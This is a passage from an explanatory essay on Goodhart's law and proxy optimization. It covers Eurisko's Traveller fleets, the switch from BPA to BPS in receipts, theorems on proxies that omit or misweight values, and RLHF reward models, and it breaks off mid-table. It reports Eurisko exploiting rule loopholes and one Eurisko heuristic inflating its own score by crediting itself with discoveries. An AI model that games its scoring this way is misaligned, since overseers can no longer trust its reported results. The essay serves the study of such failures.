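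Lenat wrote that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one of them, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't reduce the agility of the whole fleet. This looks like a close substitute for the exchange with the tenders, because both get a damaged ship out of the front line. Sinking the ship was a greater sacrifice, but it became worthwhile once the directors had made the exchange too slow. Lenat lists the tactic among the new opportunities that the changed rules opened up, though, and doesn't say that the program arrived at it by adapting the old manoeuvre.

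The rest of the 1982 fleet was very different from the 1981 fleet. The main ships of 1981 were slow and heavily armoured, while most of those in 1982 were very fast and had no armour. A ship with massive weapons and practically no defence made the difference in the final, in place of the small ship that nobody could hit. The search still selected for winning simulated battles, but under the new rules the best designs were in a different part of the design space. So the tournaments are good evidence that a search can find new loopholes after somebody closes the old ones, but they provide only one plausible example of a substitute that stayed close to what the rules had stopped.

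Eurisko's fleets also differ from the happiness example in who suffered. Eurisko's designer, Lenat, got what he wanted. He said that finding loopholes instead of genuine naval insights was "not in itself bad", because his goal was to win the tournament. The tournament directors wrote the patches. They wanted a contest between sensible fleets and had no control over the program's goal. In this respect, the case is closer to lawmakers closing a company's tax loopholes than to programmers patching their own AI.

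Lenat did run into a problem of the second kind inside Eurisko. The program scored the worth of each heuristic, and one new heuristic quickly rose almost to the maximum of 999. Lenat found that it did nothing useful. It just added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. He found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually moved a small part of the code out of their reach. This protected the scoring from every heuristic, whereas a rule against this particular trick would have left the others free to try a variation.

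It is uncertain how much of the winning design came from the program. Lenat let it run overnight and went through the results each morning, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko about 40%, and said neither could have won alone. He also said that the program came up with all the innovative designs. The LessWrong post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* argues that even 40% is probably too generous, since Lenat was promoting his software, and that Eurisko may have been mainly a tool for tedious calculations.

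The fleet is better documented than the process that produced it. Lenat said that a complete listing had appeared in print, and a copy posted on a game publisher's forum, *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, has the same 96 ships and the same 75 of one class. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, recounts that Lenat kept the code private for decades and later said he had no copy, until a search of Stanford's archives in 2023 found one. The repository *EURISKO*, by seveno4, now has a runnable version. But we can't tell from the code alone what Lenat threw out each morning. If he steered the search towards the self-sinking ship, then that example reflects his own ingenuity with a simulator as much as the program's search.

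### Bisphenol A and bisphenol S in shop receipts

People produce close substitutes without any program, and the European Union has recorded the tonnage involved in one case. Shops print receipts on thermal paper, which is coated with a colourless dye and a chemical called a developer. When the printer heats the paper, the developer reacts with the dye and darkens it. For years the most common developer in the EU was bisphenol A (BPA).

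The EU classifies BPA as a substance that may damage fertility and as an endocrine disruptor, a substance that interferes with hormones. In 2014 France proposed a restriction because of the risk to people who handle receipts at work, mainly cashiers. The EU adopted one in December 2016 and gave the industry three years to adapt. From 2 January 2020, the EU banned the sale of thermal paper containing 0.02% or more BPA by weight. The entry in *Annex XVII to REACH*, published by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), lists only BPA.

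The Commission asked ECHA to watch what the paper manufacturers did. ECHA's *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020) gives the amount of paper sold with each type of developer, here in thousands of tonnes:

| Developer | 2014 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisphenol A | 247 | 237 | 136 |
| Bisphenol S | 64 | 104 | 187 |
| Others | 115 | 150 | 154 |
| All thermal paper | 427 | 491 | 477 |

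In the last year before the ban, sales of paper with BPA fell by 101,000 tonnes. Sales of paper with bisphenol S (BPS) rose by 83,000 tonnes, while sales of paper with all other developers rose by less than 4,000 tonnes in total. These figures are partly estimates, because ECHA had to assume which developers were used in paper from some of the main exporting countries. But figures from the European manufacturers' association show the same pattern. Its members, who had about 65% of the market, sold 106,000 tonnes less BPA paper and 79,000 tonnes more BPS paper. ECHA expected BPS paper to reach 307,000 tonnes by 2022, assuming that three quarters of the remaining BPA paper would switch to BPS.

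Regulators had expected this substitution, and France had named BPS as the most likely replacement. The regulatory news site Chemycal reports that ECHA's committee for risk assessment warned before the ban that BPS might have a similar toxicological profile and cause similar harm. The campaign group ChemSec went further, describing the two chemicals as having equal intrinsic properties. The committee's wording is the safer guide to what people knew at the time, which was that they had good reason to suspect a shared hazard. The evidence against BPA was already strong enough for an official classification.

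The molecules' similar structure explains the suspicion. Each consists of two phenol rings joined by a bridge, and only the bridge differs. The rings carry slightly acidic groups, and their acidity turns the dye dark. The same rings and groups also help BPA attach to the body's oestrogen receptors. A manufacturer who looks for a chemical that works like BPA in a printer may therefore choose one that also acts like BPA in a cashier's body.

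In general, a substitute has to keep whatever made the banned option useful, and it will also keep the harm if both come from the same feature. If they come from different features, a replacement can be harmless. About a third of the thermal paper sold in 2019 used other developers, some of which aren't phenols, so printing a receipt doesn't require a bisphenol. In the happiness example, the plans score well because they produce pleasure directly, without improving anyone's life, and that is also what is wrong with them.

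The receipts case meets Arbital's conditions fairly well. Manufacturers kept looking for paper that prints, there are many possible molecules, and the restriction defined the hazard by naming one substance. But the policy space didn't widen, because BPS was already in 15% of thermal paper in 2014 and nobody had to invent a substitute. The officials who assessed the restriction had named BPS as a concern, but the restriction left it legal, so their foresight didn't prevent the switch.

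Health campaigners call this "regrettable substitution". In May 2020, the charity CHEM Trust called for a restriction on bisphenols as a group, the Food Packaging Forum reported. Switzerland had already banned bisphenol A and bisphenol S from receipts in June 2019, according to Plasteurope's *Switzerland bans bisphenol A and bisphenol S in thermal paper*. That ban covers the expected substitute, but it names individual chemicals, so a third bisphenol would still be legal. German authorities later prepared a proposal to restrict several bisphenols together across the EU, according to TÜV Rheinland's *EU*.

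The EU adopted a wider rule for materials that touch food, such as the coatings inside cans. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024) doesn't apply to receipts, but it covers BPA together with other bisphenols and their derivatives that have a "harmonised classification for specific hazardous properties", an official hazard category that applies throughout the EU. The ban took effect in January 2025, according to the Commission's *EU prohibition on the use and trade of Bisphenol A* (2025), but manufacturers without an exemption must comply from July 2026, according to *Ban on bisphenol A and other bisphenols in materials and articles* by the French institute INERIS.

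This patch is different because it refers to the hazard as well as to the chemical family, so a manufacturer can't escape it by changing the bridge between the rings if the new molecule has the same official classification. But the rule doesn't cover a developer or coating from outside the family, however harmful. Within the family, it can exclude only hazards that somebody has already found, because an untested bisphenol has no classification. A close substitute therefore remains possible for as long as the testing takes.

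## A recommender system given two of four values: theorems on omitted attributes

The restriction on bisphenol A left out other suspect chemicals, and manufacturers switched to one of them. A goal can also leave things out, and harm can follow even if nobody has banned anything. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a reply to Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered a system that optimizes over n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If one of those variables matters to people, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

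The remark doesn't explain why an optimizer would change a variable that its objective doesn't depend on, since doing so adds nothing to the score. The helpline software cut calls short because every minute it took from one caller made room for another call. This suggests that an omitted variable goes to an extreme when it competes with something in the objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this competition mathematically.

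### The model

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the designer cares about. True utility rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Each state has a cost, which also rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if its cost fits the budget. Each attribute also has a lower bound. Both true utility and cost are continuous, so a tiny change in the state never makes either jump.

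The designer can't change the world herself and has to work through an AI system. She gives it a proxy that depends on J of the L attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each attribute it includes. The system then moves the world from its initial state through a series of feasible states. It may take any route, as long as the proxy score eventually approaches the highest value the limits allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the system, so their results apply to any optimizer that meets this condition.

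The model contains no noise, and the system measures the attributes in its proxy perfectly. This rules out regressional Goodhart, where the chosen option's score is partly luck. Nobody adds a patch either, so any loss must come from what the proxy omits.

### Four values and a limited budget

The paper's example is a recommender system, which decides what posts or videos people see. Its designers care about four attributes:

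- A: advertising revenue
- B: the quality of engagement, meaning how many of the interactions are meaningful
- C: the diversity of the content
- D: the well-being of the community

True utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and their screens have limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. The higher an attribute already is, the more of this limit a further increase uses. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the sum, while raising it from 7 to 8 adds 15.

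Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, A + B, and leave out diversity and well-being. Let every attribute have a lower bound of 0.

Suppose the service first shows posts in chronological order. People see varied content and get on well, but the company earns little. The state is (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses the whole budget. The system then raises A and B together and lowers C and D together to stay within the budget.

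| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

The proxy and true utility rise together through the third row, so anyone who checked the proxy over this range would have found it excellent. After that, the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls, which is the pattern of extremal Goodhart. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a curve of the same shape for their example and find that true utility eventually drops whichever two attributes the designers choose.

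The turn happens because the exchange rate between the attributes changes. At the start, gaining a point of revenue reduces diversity by about a seventh of a point, because a point of diversity takes the most resources there and a point of revenue the least. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the rate is one for one. At (7, 7, 1, 1) about seven points of diversity are lost per point of revenue gained, and the rate keeps getting worse. Raising the proxy by its last 0.14 points lowers true utility by nearly two points.

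The starting point and the route are only examples. In the model, the system could also remove all diversity and well-being first, lowering true utility to 2, and then raise revenue and engagement. True utility would still end at 14.1. The starting point determines whether this is a loss. A service that started at (2, 2, 2, 2), with a true utility of 8, would end up better off.

### Theorem 1: why omitted attributes end at their minimum

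Both omitted attributes reach zero because of a general result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1: if the system's path settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. To prove it, suppose that some omitted attribute, say diversity, is still above its lower bound in the final state.

1. Lower diversity slightly. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy doesn't depend on diversity.
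2. The cost of the state falls, because cost rises with every attribute. This frees part of the budget.
3. Spend the freed budget on an attribute in the proxy, such as revenue. Because cost is continuous, a small enough increase will fit.
4. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than the supposed final state.

This contradicts the fact that the system settles only where the proxy score is at its maximum, so diversity must already have been at its lower bound. At (7, 7, 1, 1), for instance, halving diversity frees 0.75 units of budget, which raises revenue from 7 to about 7.05. The designers lose much more from this change than they gain, but the proxy includes only the gain.

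This is edge instantiation in a nonlinear problem. In the diet of flour and potatoes, the best solution was at a corner because each swap was worth as much as the one before. The recommender's budget is curved, and revenue and engagement quality share it equally. Only the omitted attributes go to an extreme. Theorem 1 therefore supports Yudkowsky's hypothesis for goals that omit something competing for the same resources. If the model's assumptions hold, what Russell said happens "often" always happens.

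Several of those assumptions do real work:

- *Every attribute uses up resources.* If well-being took no attention or screen space, lowering it would free nothing, and the system would have no reason to touch it. If unhappy users left and took their revenue with them, the system would even have a reason to keep well-being up. The model excludes both cases.
- *The proxy always rises.* Suppose it levelled off once revenue and engagement quality both reached 5. The system could then stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state of all. It could also stop at (5, 5, 0, 0), which has the same proxy score and half the true utility, because nothing in the proxy distinguishes the two.
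- *The system optimizes completely.* If it stops early, it can stop anywhere on the way, including at the best state.
- *The path settles.* Without lower bounds, the proxy may be able to rise forever, and then there is no final state for the theorem to describe.

Continuity also matters, because if the service could sell advertisements only in large blocks, reducing diversity slightly might not free enough of the budget for another block.

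Theorem 1 doesn't show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the result is unsurprising and that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". If the omitted attribute matters little compared with the gains from reducing it, the designer may want it at its minimum.

### Theorem 2: when the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 is about how bad the final state can be. It requires that, for every level of true utility u, the set of states whose cost fits the budget and whose true utility is at least u is compact, meaning that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either exceed the budget or become worse than u. The condition ignores the attributes' lower bounds, which are handled separately.

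If the condition holds, then for any level u, any incomplete proxy and any omitted attribute, there is a number B such that whenever the attribute's lower bound is below B, a system that maximizes the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower. Since this is true for every u, the loss can be as large as we like if the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper about the same model, gives a simpler example. The attributes are happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true utility is x + y. The budget constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. Neth sets the lower bound of beauty at 0, but we can see what happens if it is lower.

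| Lower bound of beauty | Happiness at the end | True utility at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Happiness can't exceed about 4.32, because 2ˣ can't exceed 20. Reducing beauty from 0 to −100 raises happiness by less than 0.08. The system still makes this trade, because any gain in happiness raises the proxy, which doesn't include beauty.

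The same example shows how the proof works. For u = 0, the compactness condition guarantees that one of the affordable states with a true utility of at least 0 has the highest happiness. Here, that state has happiness of about 4.318 and beauty of about −4.318. If beauty can fall any lower, the system can free a little more budget and raise happiness above 4.318. No affordable state with a true utility of at least 0 has that much happiness, so true utility must be negative whenever the proxy score is above 4.318. The same argument works for any other u.

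In a single world with fixed lower bounds, the loss is still finite, because true utility can't fall below its value when every attribute is at its minimum. Theorem 2 compares worlds in which these bounds are progressively lower. Real attributes differ in how low their bounds are. A video feed can't get less diverse than one video repeated, but a community's well-being could fall a long way.

### What happens without the conditions

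Theorem 2 also includes the converse. If the compactness condition fails, some incomplete proxy has a route to its maximum along which true utility keeps returning to at least some fixed level. Neth gives an example in which x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the system gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much to the designer, so she is happy for the system to push x as low as it can.

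But her choice of proxy was lucky. If she had chosen x, each trade would have lost her a point, and with no lower bound on y, her losses would have been unlimited. Theorem 2 needs its condition because it covers every incomplete proxy, including lucky choices like hers.

The trades in this example never get worse, because the exchange rate is constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 1 describes a common kind of world where they do get worse. It uses the *sensitivity* of an attribute, which is the extra utility from a little more of the attribute divided by the extra cost. This measures how much utility the designer gets for each unit of resources she spends on it. The compactness condition holds if:

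- the sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute increases, and eventually approaches zero;
- both utility and cost are sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, so that attributes don't interact;
- the marginal cost of each attribute never falls below some fixed positive amount.

To see why, suppose the world moves in a straight line away from its present state. If no attribute falls, the cost rises by at least a fixed amount per step until it exceeds the budget. If some attributes fall to free resources for others, the resources spent on the rising ones produce less and less utility, while taking resources from the falling ones loses at least as much utility as before. Eventually the losses exceed the gains, and every further step lowers total utility. The sensitivity can decline either because people value each extra unit less or because each extra unit takes more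 resources, and both are common.

In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right two attributes for that state. At (7, 7, 1, 1) the sensitivities are swapped, and the proxy contains the two attributes least worth raising. That is why the same paper covers updating the proxy as the world changes.

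The recommender doesn't satisfy the conditions of Proposition 1, because the marginal cost of an attribute shrinks to zero as the attribute approaches zero. A caption in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper attributes the example's losses to Theorem 2, but the example doesn't satisfy all of that theorem's assumptions either. The states within budget do form a compact set, but the theorem also requires cost to rise with every attribute everywhere, and a sum of squares does so only above zero. Squaring gives −3 the same cost as 3, so lowering diversity below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it. Even if diversity had no lower bound, the system would stop lowering it at zero, and true utility would never end below 14.1. The example therefore illustrates Theorem 1 well, but the loss it shows is limited. To illustrate an unlimited loss, we need a cost function like Neth's, where lowering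 an omitted attribute always frees a little more budget.

The loss also depends on how much the proxy leaves out. If the designers could measure diversity and used A + B + C, the system would end with about 5.8 points of each and no well-being. True utility would be 17.3, which is better than at the start. Using revenue alone would lead to (10, 0, 0, 0), with a true utility of 10. In this example, an incomplete proxy can still leave the designers better off, even though every such proxy sacrifices whatever it omits.

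### Neth's objections

Neth calls a proxy like A + B a *subset proxy*, because it depends on only some of the attributes in true utility. He points out that proxies can also fall short in ways the model doesn't cover directly. A proxy may include every attribute but combine them too simply. If true utility is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights α and β, people may just add x and y. Or the proxy and true utility may have no attributes in common. Somebody who cares only about x may measure y because she believes the two are correlated. The helpline director's count was partly like this, because she valued completed calls as a sign of repairs, not for their own sake.

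Neth shows that Theorem 1 still applies when the designer picked the proxy for its correlation with what she wants. The proof requires the proxy to rise with y, but it never uses the assumption that true utility does. If x and y compete for resources, maximizing y drives x to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated before. He suggests that this helps explain why correlations disappear under optimization pressure. On the helpline, repairs and completed calls competed for the same minutes. But the model contains no probabilities, so it can't represent the correlation, and we can't use it to predict how long such a proxy will keep working.

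Neth thinks subset proxies are still worth studying, since people often omit an attribute simply because they can't measure it. He mainly criticizes the compactness condition, which he thinks is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

The compactness condition is too weak because it doesn't imply that the designer loses any utility. It holds in the example of happiness and beauty. But if the world starts at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4, and beauty can't fall below 0, the system ends at a true utility of 4.25. The designer gains because the lower bound limits how much beauty can be lost. To conclude that she loses, we would also have to know that some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and the condition doesn't guarantee that.

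The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes any true utility function with a lower bound. Neth uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), to rescale true utility so that it always lies between 0 and 1 while all states stay in the same order. The system still ends in the same corner, and people like that outcome no better than before. But every feasible state now has a utility above 0, and the feasible states extend without limit toward less happiness and less beauty. Compactness therefore fails, although nothing about the world or anyone's preferences among its states has changed.

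This doesn't refute Theorem 2, which has to exclude utility functions with a floor because a floor limits how large a loss can be. But it shows that the theorem addresses a narrower question than the one most designers have, which is whether the proxy will leave them worse off than they are now.

For that question, Neth proposes conditions that concern the final state directly. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that maximizes true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. By Theorem 1, maximizing the proxy puts all the omitted attributes at their minimum, so it can't lead to the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present state. Maximizing the proxy must then lower true utility. Neth gives the example of a university department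 that maximizes its number of publications. If no number of papers could make up for their having no significance, the department will end up worse off than it started.

The rescaling affects neither condition, because both depend only on how the states are ranked. But Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be, as the recommender shows. The service starts with a true utility of 16 and ends at 14.1, so the designers lose. Yet a state with no diversity can have a true utility of 17.3 if well-being stays high, and vice versa, so neither omitted attribute satisfies the condition on its own. The designers end up worse off because they lose both attributes. It would therefore be enough to compare the present state with states in which every omitted attribute is at its minimum, the best of which has a true utility of 14.1.

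Neth also defines two measures of the loss from optimizing a proxy. The ideal loss is the gap in true utility between the best feasible state and the state the proxy leads to, and the actual loss is the gap between the present state and that same state. In the recommender example, the ideal loss is about 5.9 and the actual loss is about 1.9. The designers could therefore give up as much as 5.9 points to measure and maximize true utility instead, and be no worse off than with the proxy.

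These results all concern the long run, which Neth considers the model's most important limitation. Neither his conditions nor the theorems determine when a proxy will start to do harm, since that depends on the route, and the model allows any route. The harm could start at once or after years in which the proxy works well.

### All four values with the wrong weights

Neth's example of a proxy that includes everything but combines it wrongly needs a different theorem. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues proved one in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (August 2026). They imagine researchers who train an agent until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, and then deploy it. The agent's optimizing power can grow without limit, and as it grows, probability concentrates on the states that the agent values most. They call the agent's values *η-catastrophic* if expected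 human value ends up at η or below, whatever the starting probabilities and the agent's method of optimization.

In this version of the test, the agent must care about every attribute that humans care about and always prefer more of each to less. It may still trade one attribute against another at the wrong rate, so Cross and colleagues call its values a *tradeoff proxy*. The Pareto frontier is the set of states where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Theorem 6.1 states that, if the set of feasible attribute levels is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on this frontier has a true utility of η or less.

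One direction of the proof follows from the fact that, away from the frontier, the agent can always raise one attribute without lowering another. The state it values most must therefore be on the frontier, so if every frontier state has a true utility above η, no tradeoff proxy can bring true utility down to η. The other direction takes up most of the proof. Cross and colleagues show how to construct a proxy for any point on the frontier that rises with every attribute and reaches its highest value only at that point.

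On the recommender's frontier, true utility is lowest in the states where the whole budget goes to one attribute, such as (10, 0, 0, 0). By Theorem 6.1, some proxy that includes revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being leads to a service with only revenue. That service's true utility would be 10, less than the 14.1 the designers got by leaving out two attributes.

That proxy has to be very wrong, though. Suppose the proxy is a weighted sum of the four attributes. Because the budget is a sum of squares, the system ends at a state where the attributes are in the same proportions as their weights.

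| Weights on A, B, C, D | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | (6.7, 6.7, 2.2, 2.2) | 17.9 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 16 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| 100, 1, 1, 1 | (10.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 10.3 |

If the designers give revenue and engagement quality three times their proper weight, they still end up better off than at the start. They break even at seven times the proper weight. They get close to the worst state on the frontier only if they weight revenue about a hundred times as heavily as each of the other values.

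The system is this forgiving because its budget is curved. Cross and colleagues give an example with a straight limit, in which people value 2a + b but the agent maximises a + 2b. If a + b can be at most 10 and neither can be negative, the agent puts everything into b, and people get 10 points when they could have had 20. Under a limit like this, the agent puts everything into the wrong attribute as soon as its weights favour it. In the paper's main illustration, a restaurant agent's objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One possible proxy for the tradeoff between them leads the agent to buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely, even though it has accurate data about both.

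The test gives some protection. An agent with a tradeoff proxy won't waste resources, since it always ends on the frontier. The recommender's worst feasible state is (0, 0, 0, 0), and no tradeoff proxy leads there. Such a proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if the feasible set contains a state that is strictly better than each of the others in some respect and strictly worse in another. Cross and colleagues draw a rhombus with such a point and admit that such shapes aren't very natural.

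### Values that agree almost everywhere

Designers rarely know which attributes a trained system has learned, so they may prefer to compare its judgements with their own. Cross and colleagues ask how much agreement would be enough. Their simplest case is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches and so has four options.

| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
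| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four states, but it will choose the fourth. One way to model growing optimizing power is to give each state a probability proportional to e^(kv), where k is the power and v is the agent's value for that state. At k = 0, all four states are equally likely, and the average human value is 0.5. At k = 10, the crash has a probability of 70%, and the average is 0.26. At k = 100, the crash is practically certain.

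A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, and an agent that agrees with people about all but one of them could still choose a crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, only a test that rules out every disagreement can exclude such an agent. If people consider some states perfect, the test can be a little looser, because such an agent must also be wrong about all of those states.

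Theorem 5.1 extends this to a continuous world, where a state is a point in an n-dimensional cube and values range from 0 to 1. An agent's value passes the test if, for a randomly drawn state, the probability that it differs from the human value by more than a tolerance α is less than β. However small α and β are, some agent values that pass are still catastrophic, meaning that expected human value falls to its minimum as optimizing power grows.

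The proof constructs the agent's values by modifying the human values. At the worst state, where the human values equal 0, it adds a thin spike that rises to 1. It then lowers the highest values elsewhere by less than α, so that the tip of the spike is the agent's only optimum. A second spike, pointing downwards, ensures that the agent's values still reach 0 somewhere. Outside the spikes, the agent's values never differ from the human values by more than the tolerance. The spikes can be thin enough that the chance of drawing a state inside one is less than any given β, but an increasingly strong optimizer still ends up at the tip of the upward spike.

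In a world with many dimensions, random tests can miss a spike that doesn't look thin. A ball whose radius is a tenth of the cube's width fills about 0.4% of a three-dimensional cube, so a test of a few thousand random states would almost certainly hit it. In ten dimensions, a ball of the same radius fills about one part in four billion, and a test of a million random states would have about one chance in 4,000 of hitting it. The rare plans that flood the workshop are hard to catch for the same reason, because random checks are unlikely to include the states that a search for the maximum finds.

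Theorems 5.1 and 6.1 show that bad proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues call the spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strict test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with people. We would not expect a learning process to find by accident a value function that copies human judgement everywhere except around the worst state in the world, where it suddenly reverses. The theorem does rule out the claim that near-perfect agreement on random states guarantees safety by itself. That guarantee requires a further assumption about what kinds of values training tends to produce.

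To estimate how likely a spike is, rather than only show that one can exist, we would need a probability for each value function that training might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest starting from evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, which would make a spike less likely if it needs a longer description than the values it spoils. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and a suitable choice of language can make the probability of any particular function as high or as low as one likes. An estimate would therefore require knowing which language a real training process in effect uses, which they leave as an open problem.

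## A truncated bell curve and a learned reward: proxies that fail outside their usual range

Extremal Goodhart can occur without value functions as contrived as Cross and colleagues' spiked ones, which training is unlikely to produce by accident. In his 2017 post, Garrabrant illustrated it with two bell curves and a circle, an example we can work out numerically.

### Two bell curves inside a circle

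Let U be the proxy and V the true utility. Each follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Each option is a point (U, V). Suppose only points within a circle of radius 5 are possible, so U² + V² is at most 25.

The circle excludes only about one point in 5,000, so anyone who checked a few thousand random points would measure a correlation of 0.8 and see little sign of the limit. They would predict from this correlation that V is, on average, 0.8 times U.

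| U | V predicted from the correlation | Highest V inside the circle | Average V inside the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

At U = 3 the circle hardly matters. At U = 4 even the best possible V is below the prediction, and at U = 5 the only possible point has a V of 0. (Garrabrant wrote the limit as U² + V² < n and put this end point near U = n. It should be the square root of n, which is 5 here and not 25.)

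Optimization pressure in this example is the number of points we draw before taking the one with the highest U. The point chosen from 1,000 typically has a V of about 2.5, and the point chosen from 20,000 has about 2.7. Beyond that, drawing more points lowers V, but slowly, to about 2.4 with a million points and about 1.2 with a trillion. Only one point in 45 trillion has a U above 4.9, so a random search would almost never find one. A system that can construct an option with a high U, instead of drawing points at random, could reach that region much sooner.

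Regressional Goodhart is present in every row except at the edge, where the last column is exactly zero and the circle alone determines the answer. At U = 3, for example, V averages only 2.4. Without the circle, this shortfall would remain, but a higher U would always mean a higher V on average. At U = 4.9, the score exceeds the average V by four points. One point is the ordinary regressional shortfall, from 4.9 to 3.9, and the circle accounts for the other three. We can separate the two effects this precisely only because we know the whole distribution.

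### Tall basketball players

A reader of the post suggested height as a proxy for basketball ability. The best player in the league at the time was 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a randomly chosen seven-foot man in his twenties would probably be good at basketball but not good enough to play professionally. This is an example of regressional Goodhart. A coach who knew only people's heights would still do well to pick the seven-footer over somebody of average height.

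Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, grew to 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk, had little feeling in his legs and feet, and died at 22. Picking him for a basketball team because of his height would have been an example of extremal Goodhart, since he would have played worse than an ordinary seven-footer.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways a proxy can fail outside its usual range. In a *change in regime*, the proxy's relationship to the goal changes beyond some point. Wadlow is an example, because his height had a different cause from most tall people's. In *model insufficiency*, the relationship stays the same throughout, but the model of it is too simple, for instance a straight line fitted to part of a curve. The line may be accurate over the observed range and badly wrong beyond it.

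Another reader raised the less obvious case of a player who is 215 centimetres tall, when the professional average is 198. So few people are that tall that it is hard to tell whether extra height still helps. Better data from the ordinary range might show that the relationship between height and playing ability is curved rather than linear, but no amount of it would show a pituitary disorder that occurs only outside that range.

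### When optimization causes the shift

Garrabrant's own example was sugar. Our ancestors evolved to like it at a time when it was scarce and a sign of nutritious food. People then became very good at getting it and now eat so much that it makes them ill.

A commenter objected that extrapolating beyond the range of one's data isn't Goodhart's law. He wanted to keep the term for cases where the signal or the goal stays within its usual range but the two no longer occur together, as when artificial sweeteners provide sweetness without calories. Garrabrant agreed that a mismatch between old and new conditions isn't enough to count as Goodhart's law. He thought it counted only if the conditions differ because the proxy is large, and the proxy is large because somebody is optimizing it.

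I think Garrabrant's usage is more helpful here. Searching less hard wouldn't protect the helpline from a storm, but it would avoid the shift in the circle example. There, the population of points never changes, and the only shift is from the points somebody checked to the point the search selects. The sweetener case is closer to metric manipulation, like hanging up on callers to raise the count.

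### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

A proxy can fail at high scores because of a hard limit, like the circle. It can also fail because its errors are occasionally enormous, which matters for language models because developers often train them on a learned proxy.

A *reward model* is a network that learns to score responses from people's comparisons of them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce responses that score highly. They usually also penalize it for moving far from the *base policy*, the model as it behaved before this training. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the responses the new policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. They hope that a policy close to the base will keep producing responses that the reward model can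 score reliably.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this depends on the error X in the proxy U = V + X, where V is true utility. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, as the bell curve is.

Suppose a new policy raises the probability of a reward above a threshold t to 10/t, and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average reward rises by at least about ten points, whatever t is. The table gives the divergence this requires for two kinds of tail. The base policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

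| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
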